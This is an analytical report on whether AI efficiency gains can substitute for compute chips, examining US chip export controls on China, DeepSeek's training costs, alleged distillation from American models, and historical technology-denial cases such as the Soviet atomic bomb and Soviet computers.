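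Lenders are already more cautious about smaller suppliers. Patience reports that the unsecured bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, yield about 15%. Patience also reports that a contract worth up to $44.6 billion between Anthropic and another supplier, Nscale, depends on financing that nobody has yet found. But Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, concludes from Anthropic's plans that money is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute at the frontier.

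Investment optimism could explain a good deal of the spending on research chips, but it does not explain why paying customers run into limits. Customers paid Anthropic $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, against $2.4 billion in serving costs, and they wanted more than it could supply. But serving took at most 27% of the company's compute spending. Most of the rest pays off only if future models are worth what they cost, so a fall in confidence would reduce that spending first.

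Some businesses with rising AI bills found that they did not need the most advanced models for most tasks and moved some work to cheap open-weight models from China, according to Mint's *The AI price war is heating up*.

### A task that someone needs to do only once

Efficiency frees the most chips when the amount of work is fixed. Pilz and colleagues report that the compute needed to train an image classifier as good as AlexNet, a landmark 2012 model, fell by 97.7% between 2012 and 2019. Anyone who still wanted only that level of performance needed about one forty-fourth as much compute and had no reason to use the rest.

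A dangerous capability can work the same way. Suppose a frontier model could help someone design a weapon with $1 million of inference, and the designer needed the result only once. If the cost falls 5× a year, in line with the estimate for GPQA Diamond, the job costs $200,000 after one year, $40,000 after two and $8,000 after three. At $2 per chip-hour, the rental price DeepSeek assumed in its disclosure, $8,000 pays for an eight-chip server for three weeks. Neither a developer's waiting list nor a limit on large chip purchases would stop such a person.

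The first year may matter most. Gundlach and colleagues found that, on GPQA Diamond, costs fell by about 31× a year for the highest range of scores but only 1.7× for the lowest. If the faster rate applied to designing the weapon, a $1 million job would cost about $32,000 a year later. Multiple-choice science questions are a poor stand-in for weapon design, and the highest range covers only a few models over a short period, so the speed of the fall is very uncertain, though its direction is much less so.

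Even here, chips limit who can do the job first, because the frontier model is expensive to train and run when the capability appears. They also limit who can repeat the work at scale. A group that needs one design can wait for the price to fall and rent a server, but a group that wants thousands of agents attacking computer networks every day needs a fleet of servers that grows with the number of agents.

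## Chinese developers under chip controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the chips that Chinese developers can buy, while most published techniques have stayed open to them. If know-how could replace hardware, these developers should have kept up anyway. The comparison is rough because the rules changed often, Chinese companies found legal and illegal ways around them, and the Chinese government now also limits chip purchases.

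### The rules since 2022

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security released the first set of controls on 7 October 2022. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened them a year later, and more rules followed.

| Date | Rule | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | Barred Nvidia's A100 and H100 but left the H800 legal |
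| October 2023 | Tighter limits on performance | Barred the H800 but left the much slower H20 legal |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory next to an AI processor | Made it harder for Chinese companies to build their own AI chips |
| January 2025 | Stricter checks by chip factories on their customers | Made it harder to order banned chips from foreign factories |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200 | Allowed limited sales of a chip two generations behind Nvidia's best |
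| November 2026 | Licences for data centres that serve Chinese companies | Limited the chips that Chinese companies can rent abroad |

Several of these rules arrived late. According to RAND, the Commerce Department realised within a month that its controls did not cover the H800, but took a year to ban it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) came out in December 2024, five months after reports of the plan to restrict memory, and RAND thinks Chinese companies used the time to stockpile enough memory to last a while. The Bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) followed reports that TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, had made at least several hundred thousand processors for Huawei's AI chips.

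President Trump loosened the controls in December 2025, when he decided to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese buyers. The Bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, replaced a presumption of refusal with a review of each application. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay American orders, that an independent American laboratory will test the chips, and that the buyer will screen anyone who uses them remotely. Shipments of a given chip to China also cannot exceed half the number its maker has shipped to customers in the United States.

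The United States approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to ten Chinese companies, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Some approvals look careless. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* reports that the New York Times visited the registered address of one approved buyer, New Matrix, and found an empty building.

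Chinese import approval then became a tighter limit than American export controls. In July 2026 the American official Jeffrey Kessler said that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). China began licensing imports case by case in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that American licences covered up to about 100,000 chips per company, but that most of the chips had to stay outside the mainland. According to anonymous sources in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong by November, while several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. The article attributes the delay to Beijing's reluctance to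 depend on American technology.

The H200 calculates about as fast as the H100, so the Hong Kong stockpile amounts to roughly a third of the compute Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025. If Beijing released the stockpile, the supply of chips to Chinese developers would grow far more than it did in the first ten months of licensing.

The chips stockpiled in Hong Kong may never reach Chinese developers. On 17 November Nvidia announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping the H200 and related chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter, as The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports. That would be only $4,000 for each chip in Hong Kong, so Chinese companies have probably not yet paid for most of the stockpile. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remain barred, although Trump has suggested allowing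 them in two or three years, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

The newest rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, covers rented chips. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of processing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the threshold as the equivalent of about 750 H100s. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that operate as one. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, with exceptions for American companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates.

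The threshold limits large training runs much more than experiments. On 750 chips, a developer could repeat the final training run of DeepSeek's V3 in about five months. On the same chips, the experiments needed to develop the typical technique that Barnett expects researchers to invent in 2028 would take about nine weeks. A company might also rent 750 chips from each of several unconnected data centres and run many small experiments across them, though it could not combine them for one large run.

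### What DeepSeek reported

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, the following month. The V3 technical report puts the model's final training run at 2.788 million H800 chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, this comes to $5.576 million, which newspapers rounded to $5.6 million. On the 2,048 chips DeepSeek used, the run would have taken about 57 days.

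The report states that the figure covers only the official training of V3, not earlier research or trial runs on the model's design, algorithms and data. The figure also leaves out salaries and, because it treats the chips as rented, the price of the cluster. If final runs took the same share of DeepSeek's R&D compute as Denain and Wu found at three other companies (10% to 23%), the compute behind V3 would have cost between $24 million and $56 million. This is only an illustration, because a company's yearly research budget supports more than one model.

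In a later *Nature* paper, DeepSeek put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at about $294,000, or 5% of the cost of V3's final training run. That figure is also incomplete, since it leaves out the cost of V3, which R1 was built on. The low added cost fits Amodei's account of a new method that was still cheap to scale up.

The $5.6 million should be compared with the cost of one training run of a similar American model, not with the billions that American companies were investing, as some observers did. Amodei put the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the Anthropic model he considered comparable, at a few tens of millions of dollars. He reasoned that if costs fall about fourfold a year, a model as good as an American one from the year before should cost a quarter as much. V3 was also somewhat weaker than the American models, which he generously counted as another factor of two, so a cost eight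 times lower would have been normal progress. He concluded that V3 was roughly as good as American models seven to ten months older, and that its cost was on trend at best.

Amodei estimated both factors in the argument himself, and he was comparing a rival's product with his company's. But Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate of a 3× annual gain from better techniques, combined with cheaper chips, comes close to his fourfold figure. V3 was surprising because a Chinese company was the first to reach this point on the cost curve and publish how it did so.

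In a July 2024 interview, five months before DeepSeek released V3, its founder Liang Wenfeng said that money had never been the company's problem, but that bans on shipping advanced chips were. His remark is good evidence that extra chips were valuable to one of the most efficient developers in the world, which makes chips and know-how marginal complements for DeepSeek. It is weaker evidence of how far the company could get without those chips.

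### Two explanations of the same model

In *DeepSeek's Disruption*, written for the British defence think tank RUSI, Tobias Feakin argues that efficiency beat the controls. He says the restrictions forced China to innovate with what it had, and that DeepSeek did so faster than anyone expected. He concludes that the most advanced AI no longer depends only on massive computing resources, and that trade restrictions alone cannot contain China. The Brookings commentary and Defence24 take a similar view.

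Feakin also recommends that the United States consider restricting weaker chips, but a wider ban would achieve little unless chips still mattered a good deal. A more modest version of his claim, that the controls slowed China less than Washington had hoped, is easier to defend.

RAND replies that V3 shows what happens when controls have gaps. DeepSeek trained it on H800s, which calculate as fast as the banned H100, and had bought 10,000 older A100s before the first rules. Lin and Heim argue that if the Commerce Department had closed the gap sooner, DeepSeek would have had to use the H20, which is 6.7 times slower than the H100. At that ratio, V3's 57-day training run would have taken about a year on the same number of chips, or required about 13,700 H20s to finish in the same time.

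Lin and Heim also question the claim that scarcity makes developers more inventive. American companies look for savings too, because their budgets are limited, and scarcity reduces the number of experiments a developer can run. If less compute led to better ideas, they write, small start-ups would lead the field. This is the weakest of the three points, because small start-ups are also short of money, data and experienced staff, and a shortage could improve a company's techniques without making it the leader.

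V3 is a weaker test of whether know-how replaces chips than either side suggests. DeepSeek's engineers had to work around slower links between chips and a small cluster, but their processors were as fast as their rivals', so V3 shows efficient engineering under mild controls. Models from 2026 are a better test because the stricter 2023 rules had more time to take effect.

### The gap in 2026

Several Chinese companies now release strong models with open weights, including DeepSeek (the V4 family), the start-up Moonshot AI (Kimi K3), Z.ai, formerly Zhipu (GLM-5.3), and the phone maker Xiaomi (MiMo-V2.6). Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models, combines the results of several tests in one index. On that index, SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (September 2026) reports scores from Xiaomi of 46.3 for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, 45 for GLM-5.3 and 44 for Kimi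 K3. VentureBeat reported 39 for DeepSeek's smaller V4.1 Flash. The leading American models scored 53 at the beginning of September, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 at the end of the month.

The index does not show how long the Chinese models will take to reach today's American scores. Epoch AI estimates that the best open models trail the frontier by about four months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, puts the gap at four to seven months on cyber tasks.

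A lag in months can be turned into a rough ratio of effective compute. If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, a developer that is behind by a factor r needs this long to reach the leader's present level:

lag in years = ln(r) / ln(g)

The table applies this to both ends of the measured range. Growth of 3× a year assumes that only techniques improve, at the older estimated rate. Growth of 12× combines that rate with budgets that grow fourfold a year, and 40× combines the same budget growth with Ho's more recent best guess of 10× for techniques. The last column gives the extra delay if the follower loses half its compute.

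| Growth in effective compute per year | Ratio implied by a 4-month lag | Ratio implied by a 7-month lag | Extra lag if the follower's compute halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.4 | 1.9 | 7.6 months |
| 12× | 2.3 | 4.3 | 3.3 months |
| 40× | 3.4 | 8.6 | 2.3 months |

The gap in spending is larger than any ratio in the table. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than MiniMax and Zhipu combined. OpenAI's R&D compute budget for that year was roughly 40 times what Z.ai spent in the year to June. If these companies had equally good techniques and turned money into capability in the same way, the Chinese ones should be further behind than they appear to be on the tests.

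Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who follows open models, calls it surprising in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that the best closed models have not pulled further ahead, given the difference in compute for training and research. Their limited lead is the strongest evidence from Chinese developers that know-how can make up for missing chips.

Part of the explanation may be that the tests overstate how good Chinese models are. Lambert thinks Chinese companies focus slightly more on benchmark scores than American ones do, and that open-model developers are very good at keeping pace on well-established tests. The lag is also measured from public release dates, so it doesn't account for models that American companies are using internally before release.

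Spending is also an imperfect measure of the compute behind a model. Anthropic's total includes the chips that serve its customers, who far outnumber those of a small Chinese start-up. The ratio is also smaller for the largest Chinese companies. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have much larger budgets than MiniMax or Z.ai and buy many chips.

Know-how also spreads quickly within China. Willison (2025) quotes Lambert's observation that many Chinese companies needed only about six months to come close to the best open models, and that some of them began building large models only after DeepSeek's success. Catching up with open models, many of them Chinese, is easier than catching up with OpenAI, but the speed does show how much a new developer gains from published weights and recipes. Chinese companies that publish their work give one another techniques that each would otherwise have to pay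 to rediscover.

### Chips that the rules missed

A comparison between Chinese and American developers also goes wrong if the Chinese ones have more compute than the rules suggest.

Some Chinese developers bought chips before the bans. DeepSeek bought A100s, for example, and may have owned many more advanced chips if the report that Amodei cites is right. Chips last for years, so a company that bought early falls behind slowly. The effect of a ban appears once the company's rivals have installed several newer generations that it cannot get. RAND therefore argues that two years was too little time to judge the controls.

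Other chips arrived illegally or through middlemen. Supply appears to fall well short of demand. CNA reports that sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s by the end of October 2026, about three times the price a year earlier. H100 rents rose much less steeply, although purchase and rental prices are not strictly comparable. Servers with Blackwell chips, which American rules ban outright, cost over 20 million yuan. Chinese companies are still paying far more than the official price for extra hardware, even though China has some of the world's best efficiency engineers.

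High chip prices are harder to explain if know-how is a good replacement for chips. But the prices may reflect a shortage of chips for serving users as much as for training, since use of Chinese companies' models is also growing rapidly. In October, Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million Nvidia RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker product that the export rules allow, with a total list price of over $35 billion.

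Renting chips abroad was the easiest way around the controls, and it was mostly legal. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that the old rules restricted sending chips to Chinese companies but let those companies remotely use chips in other countries. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, for example, rented chips to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that American officials also suspect Megaspeed of diverting banned chips to China.

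Chinese developers' total supply of compute during the past three years is unknown, because nobody outside the companies knows how much they have rented. This seriously weakens any claim that a Chinese model is an example of efficiency. A model trained in Malaysia on thousands of modern chips is good evidence of a gap in the chip controls but very weak evidence of know-how.

Chinese-made chips are partly a result of the controls, which gave Huawei and others a captive market that Nvidia would otherwise have dominated. In early 2025, RAND considered Huawei uncompetitive because its Ascend 910B was only 1.2 times better than the first Ascend 910, while leading companies were tripling performance with each generation. Huawei has since trained large models on its own chips, although Chinese chips still lack some of the capabilities of Nvidia's H200, according to CNA.

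Beijing's policy reflects this difference. Officials reportedly told companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should give priority to Chinese processors for inference. CNA cites a report that total approvals might be below 200,000 chips. The government seems to think that a weaker chip can replace Nvidia's more easily for inference than for training frontier models. It also accepts slower progress for now to build up its own industry. Some of the 2026 shortage and its effects are therefore due to Beijing's choices rather than American rules.

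### Learning from the leader's models

Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, can shorten a developer's lag without new chips. Those answers contain some of what the leader's model learned through expensive pretraining, human feedback and reinforcement learning, and the follower pays only for the tokens.

Patel argued in June 2026 that followers keep catching up because a large share of recent progress has come from know-how that rivals can extract from the finished model. If a leader improves its model by collecting thousands of good solutions to hard programming problems, a rival can ask that model to write similar solutions. But a training trick, such as a better way of adjusting the weights, leaves little trace in a model's answers, so a rival has to rediscover it, read about it or hire someone who knows it.

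The argument depends on data being the main source of progress, and the evidence for that is moderate. The controlled experiment that found larger gains from data than from recipes used web text and small models, so it did not test data from a stronger model. The argument also implies that followers would fall further behind if future gains came mostly from unpublished training methods, or if leaders stopped selling access to their best models.

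The evidence of distillation by Chinese companies comes mainly from their competitors and the American government. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The blogger ignacyrusz's post *being second best in the agi race just got way cheaper* reports that the White House's science adviser later accused Moonshot of distilling Kimi K3 from Claude Fable 5, but published no proof. The post also cites a finding that K3 identified itself as Claude 15% of the time. That is suggestive, but it doesn't prove that Moonshot collected Claude's answers itself, because a model can pick up the habit from the many pages of Claude's output on the public web.

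If each exchange Anthropic reported produced 2,000 tokens (an assumed figure), the total would be 32 billion tokens. V3's pretraining used 14.8 trillion, about 460 times as much. Distillation on this scale could not replace pretraining, which takes most of the compute in the final run, so companies that distil still need enough chips to pretrain a capable model. But distillation could matter a great deal at the later stages, where good examples are scarce and developers use far less text.

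Lambert agrees that distillation helps Chinese companies reach high benchmark scores, but attributes their ability to keep pace to plentiful talent and sufficient computing power. The quick progress of new Chinese developers supports this view, since a team without skilled engineers could not train a competitive model from another model's answers alone. No Chinese company has published a comparison of its model with and without distilled data, so how much each factor contributes is unknown.

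Even if distillation explains only part of DeepSeek's result, it weakens the case that efficiency can replace chips. RUSI's commentary itself raises the possibility that DeepSeek trained on OpenAI's data. If so, some of the compute behind V3 was OpenAI's, and the figure for V3's final training run would omit it. A developer that depends on distillation also tends to stay behind, because it needs a better model to learn from. Reinforcement learning may let the developer surpass that model on some tasks, but generating the rollouts takes more chips.

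### What a clean test would need

Ideally, a researcher would take two groups of developers with the same staff, money and data, limit one group's chips, and compare their models several years later. Nobody can do this with real companies. A useful substitute would need reliable records of the compute each developer used, including on rented chips and in experiments. It would also need tests the developers had not seen and a way to tell whether a model had learned from a rival's answers.

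Even with good data, the effect of chip controls might be hard to see. In the table above, halving a follower's compute adds only two to eight months to its lag. Epoch AI earlier estimated that Chinese models had averaged about seven months behind the American frontier since 2023, but the lag varied from one release to another by more than those two to eight months. The effect of a strict control that worked as intended could therefore look like ordinary variation between releases. The lag would also need to be measured over several years, because a company can use stockpiled chips for a while and a new cluster takes months to produce a model.

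The rule on rented chips offers a better chance than the earlier rules to measure how much chips matter, because some Chinese developers relied heavily on data centres abroad while others mostly used chips at home. If both groups were progressing at similar rates before the rule, and the first then slowed down more, the difference would be reasonable evidence of how much the lost chips mattered. The comparison would need figures on how much each company had rented. Morrison Foerster's account of the rule suggests that regulators may begin to collect these through licence applications.

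If the H200s in Hong Kong were suddenly released, researchers could make the reverse comparison, between companies that received many chips and those that received few. But Beijing would probably give more of them to the strongest companies, which would make the chips look more useful than they were.

Distillation needs a separate test. If an American developer kept its best model private for a year, and Chinese models fell behind on the tasks where that model had improved most, this would show that followers depend on the leader's outputs. If the gap stayed the same, the Chinese developers' own techniques and chips would better explain their progress.

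None of these results will come soon. Data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November 2026 to obtain a licence, so the rule on rented chips will not apply fully until mid-February 2027. Developing a frontier model takes months of experiments, followed by a training run that can last three months or more, so the first models that Chinese companies develop entirely under the new limit are unlikely to appear before the second half of 2027.

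## Past attempts to deny know-how or hardware to rivals

Chinese developers have worked under chip controls for only four years, but governments have tried to keep other technologies from their rivals for much longer. The table compares five such attempts. The lag is how far behind the rival was, which historians can observe. The delay is the part of that lag that the restrictions caused, and historians have to estimate it.

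| Case | What the leader withheld | What leaked | What then set the rival's pace | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic bomb | The design, and methods of making bomb material | A detailed design, through spies | Uranium supply and engineering | Four years between the first American and Soviet tests |
| Gas centrifuges | Designs and specialised parts | Designs from a European company | A country's own skills and its decision to try | No agreed figure |
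| Soviet computers | Computers, chipmaking equipment and some know-how | Designs, software and whole chipmaking processes | Manufacturing skill | Five to ten years in 1987 |
| Chinese jet engines | Engines and methods of making them | Western weapon systems to copy | Materials and precise machining | Still large in the late 2010s |
| Chinese chipmaking machines | The most advanced machines and, since 2022, American staff | The knowledge of the manufacturer's former employees | Precision parts, especially optics | Still unknown |

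### A stolen design and a shortage of uranium

An atomic bomb needs a design and enough fissile material (uranium or plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction). The Soviet Union obtained the design from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that developed the first bombs. According to *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (Mackenzie and Spinardi, 1995), in June 1945 he handed over a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb that the Americans tested a month later. Soviet designers set out to copy it and tested their version in August 1949. They took slightly longer than the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme, took to build the original.

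Spies had told Soviet leaders about the American project years before that, but the information did little to speed up their own. According to a Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) account of historian David Holloway's work, scientific director Igor Kurchatov could not tell his colleagues about the espionage, so he suggested promising lines of research in meetings and let them do the work independently. Soviet leaders saw no reason to hurry, even when the first American test was close.

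The Soviets were also short of uranium. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, a reactor like the one Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 would have needed far more uranium than the Soviets could get, and the main alternative needed heavy water, which they also lacked. After Hiroshima, the Soviet government made the bomb a top priority. Hundreds of thousands of prisoners worked in uranium mines and elsewhere, according to Kirkus Reviews' summary of Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb*.

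A stolen bomb design saves less time when material is also scarce. Suppose, using invented figures, that making enough plutonium takes four years and designing a bomb without help takes five. A country that does both at once has a bomb after five years. A stolen design that cuts the design work to three years saves only one year, because the plutonium still takes four. In the terms used for AI, the design and the material are bottleneck complements.

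MiGFlug's *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb*, a popular history, reports that historians credit espionage with bringing the Soviet bomb forward by one to two years. That is a substantial gain, but it implies that even perfect secrecy would have delayed the bomb by only that long.

The Americans also gave away some useful information themselves. Their use of the bombs showed that such weapons could be built, and a report they published in 1945 revealed that they had made both plutonium and the necessary form of uranium. MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*, argues that this helped the Soviets concentrate on plutonium at first instead of pursuing both materials equally fast, as the Americans had. Denain and Wu suggest that followers in AI may need less exploration for the same reason.

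### Why documents were not enough

The Soviets needed four years to build an atomic bomb even though they had the design, and Britain needed five although some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, explain this by distinguishing explicit from tacit knowledge. People can write down explicit knowledge and send it to a stranger. Tacit knowledge is what they have not put fully into words, and perhaps cannot. Most people who can ride a bicycle could not write instructions that would let someone else ride one at the first attempt.

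If making nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge, a country that steals the documents still has to develop the skills. The founders of Los Alamos underestimated how much skill they would need. In 1942 its future director, Robert Oppenheimer, thought three experienced physicists and about as many younger ones might solve the theoretical problems. Less than three years later the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff. Many of them worked on practical difficulties, such as casting high explosive into precise shapes without cracks or bubbles.

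The Soviet team met the same difficulties. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, first asked for 70 people and eventually needed many times that number. He later said that Fuchs's information "did not lessen substantially the volume of experimental work". In Britain, scientists who had been at Los Alamos could list the bomb's components but did not know how to make all of them. None of them knew how to make a container that would not react with molten plutonium. The explosive charges shrank unevenly as they set, so the British team filled the gaps with adhesive tape.

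MacKenzie and Spinardi also list approximate dates for each national programme, so readers can compare countries that had help with those that did not.

| Country | Start | First test | Years | Help with the bomb's design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None from an earlier bomb |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Detailed documents, but no experienced people |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | People who had worked at Los Alamos |
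| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | None known |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Little, though the Soviets helped with other parts of the programme |

France took as long as Britain, although it had no design to copy and no one from a successful design team. But these figures cannot show how much a design is worth, because the countries had different budgets and degrees of urgency, and each had to produce its own fissile material as well as design a weapon.

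Better evidence comes from Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, which had access to American fissile material and the documents from Los Alamos. Its first two bombs, tested in 1953, still barely exploded. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal, uses this to show how hard it is to build a weapon from explicit knowledge alone. However, part of the failure came from the laboratory's ambition in choosing an unfamiliar design.

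Pakistan is a clearer case of copying. American officials said that China had given it a tested bomb design, but one said that a "cookbook design doesn't mean that you can make a cake". Pakistan still needed several years to master the implosion system that sets off the explosion.

Other evidence suggests that the most important skills for building nuclear weapons are not so hard to acquire. When MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote in the mid-1990s, every country's first atomic test appeared to have succeeded. Since then, North Korea's first test, in 2006, produced a much smaller explosion than it had announced. Three of the four countries that built a hydrogen bomb after the United States moved from atomic to hydrogen bombs faster than the Americans had. Many of the designers who stressed the importance of judgement opposed a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a reason to stress it. Some of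 what the early teams lacked may also have been ordinary engineering knowledge that somebody could have written down.

These objections weaken the claim that tacit knowledge was decisive, but they do not refute Dennis's more modest conclusion that its absence is a "show slower". A programme without tacit knowledge will probably fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but it will not stop. A government that restricts know-how can therefore expect to gain some time, which is worth more if it has a plan for using it.

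### Centrifuges and a target that stayed still

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas very fast to separate the rare form that bombs need. Pakistan appears to have learned the method from Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company, through the engineer A. Q. Khan, who worked there in the 1970s. The theft made centrifuge designs look like one of the most important nuclear secrets, and many later controls have aimed to keep such technology and its specialised parts from other countries.

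Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, doubts that such controls can still do much. His study of centrifuge development in 20 countries concludes that almost any state could now build the basic 1960s design without foreign help or materials that export rules could block. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his finding that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with very few people and technical resources, and that access to technology stopped being an important barrier in the 1970s and 1980s. According to MIT News, he also found that existing non-proliferation policies would not have prevented past programmes.

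If Kemp is right, Khan probably saved Pakistan time rather than giving it something it could never have developed. He argues that the technology needed for a bomb has stayed much the same for half a century while countries' own industries have improved. A machine that only a few states could build in 1960 needs only ordinary engineering skill two generations later. He therefore suggests that governments work harder to change countries' reasons for wanting nuclear weapons.

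Iraq's record suggests that building a bomb was still not easy. Iraq spent heavily and bought suitable furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras from Western companies. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found at least five bomb designs, none of them final, and uranium separation had never reached the necessary scale. MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute much of this to a lack of skilled people. In 1981 Israel had also bombed the reactor that may have been Iraq's intended source of plutonium, which forced the programme to rely on uranium separation, a harder task. The purchased equipment and published knowledge did not make up for these shortages within a decade.

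Kemp's argument is strongest when a rival needs only to reach a fixed standard. A crude bomb can deter an enemy almost as well as an advanced one, so the leaders' better designs matter little. Pilz and colleagues' access effect describes the same process in AI, where a given capability becomes affordable to more people every year. Computers and jet engines differ because buyers and air forces compare them with the newest ones.

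### Soviet computers and the Bucy report

During the Cold War, most NATO members and Japan agreed, through a committee called CoCom, to restrict exports of certain products, including advanced computers, to Communist countries. In the late 1960s, the Soviet Union decided to make its own computers compatible with IBM's System/360, the leading American family, so that they could run the same kinds of software. IBM had announced System/360 in 1964, and the Soviet bloc's versions entered production in the early 1970s. Copying therefore gave Soviet users workable machines, but the design was already several years old.

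By the early 1980s much more had leaked. A Congressional Research Service (1982) briefing lists technology that the Soviets had apparently acquired, including computer designs, software, and complete industrial processes and equipment for making chips. Even so, the National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest* put the Western lead at five to ten years in 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*. If chip performance doubled every two years, as Moore's law roughly predicts, that lead meant chips with about 6 to 32 times the performance.

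The controls probably caused only part of this lag, since a centrally planned economy had many other reasons to be slow at making good computers. The newspaper also cites Defense Department studies, which estimated that the forbidden technology would save the Soviet military $500 million to $1 billion a year and that the United States would need to spend a further $7.3 billion to $14.6 billion to match the resulting advances. The department had an interest in defending the controls, and no one could check what the Soviets would have bought if allowed.

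A group of American executives and officials had already asked whether CoCom was restricting the right things. Their report, the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), is usually called the Bucy report after the group's chairman, J. Fred Bucy of the chipmaker Texas Instruments. It argues that controlling design and manufacturing know-how matters most. A government can stop sales of a product at any time, but it cannot take back know-how once someone has learned it, and the learner can use it to make further advances.

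Bucy's group asked the Defense Department to concentrate on three kinds of export: detailed instruction in how to design and make something, "keystone" equipment, and products that came with extensive training in their use or repair. Keystone equipment is the one specialised machine that a factory needs before it can use the ordinary equipment it already has. The group wanted much lighter controls on most other products.

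The reasoning depends on how actively the seller helps the buyer. The group ranked 17 ways of passing on technology in four industries. Building a complete factory for the customer, licensing with extensive teaching, and joint ventures ranked highest. Trade exhibitions, commercial literature, and ordinary product sales ranked lowest. The group also thought taking a product apart rarely reveals how to make it.

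Two of its observations complicate the recommendation to free product sales. Companies in three of the four industries had sold know-how that their competitors considered secret, often because they needed money or wanted access to a market, so know-how was hard to contain even when everyone agreed it was valuable. The group also noted that working at a large Soviet computer installation would train programmers and managers whose skills the military could use, whatever the buyer had promised.

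The recommendations also suited the industries that helped to write them. Nearly all the panel members from outside government worked for companies that made chips, aircraft, engines or instruments. Stricter control of know-how would protect these companies from foreign competitors, and lighter control of products would let them sell more. The panel's technical judgement could still be right, but military planners might have worried more about what a rival could do with the finished products.

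### Jet engines and the last part of the work

Economists and political scientists have often expected poorer countries to catch up quickly, because they can copy what others spent heavily to invent. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that catching up this way has become much harder for weapons. Imperial Germany built a battleship to match Britain's revolutionary *Dreadnought* within a few years. But modern weapons are so complex that imitation no longer saves much time or money, and China struggled for years to build a fighter comparable to the newest American ones.

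According to an article in The Washington Post, China had not yet managed to make turbofans, the jet engines used in modern fighters, that were powerful and reliable enough for its latest aircraft. The general principles are no secret, but Chinese manufacturers had not mastered the materials and processes. Errors of a fraction of a millimetre can matter, and examining a finished engine reveals little about how its maker avoided them.

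The judgement is now several years old. China has since fitted its J-20 stealth fighter with Chinese-made engines, so the shortage was a long delay rather than a permanent barrier. It is much harder to find out how these engines compare with the best American ones in power and lifespan.

Stolen information also becomes more useful as a rival catches up. The same article cites an estimate from the engineers of the F-117, an early American stealth aircraft, that the last 10% of the work accounted for 40% of the cost, which makes each percentage point of progress six times as expensive as in the first 90%. Instructions for making one difficult material could be decisive for a country that has reached this final stage, but almost useless to one that has barely started. The Bucy report similarly found that technology passes best to a recipient that already has competent specialists, suitable factories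 and a clear goal.

By this measure, AI companies in China are unusually well placed to use what they learn from others. They already train models only months behind the best American ones, so an unpublished recipe that would be of little use to most countries could save them much work.

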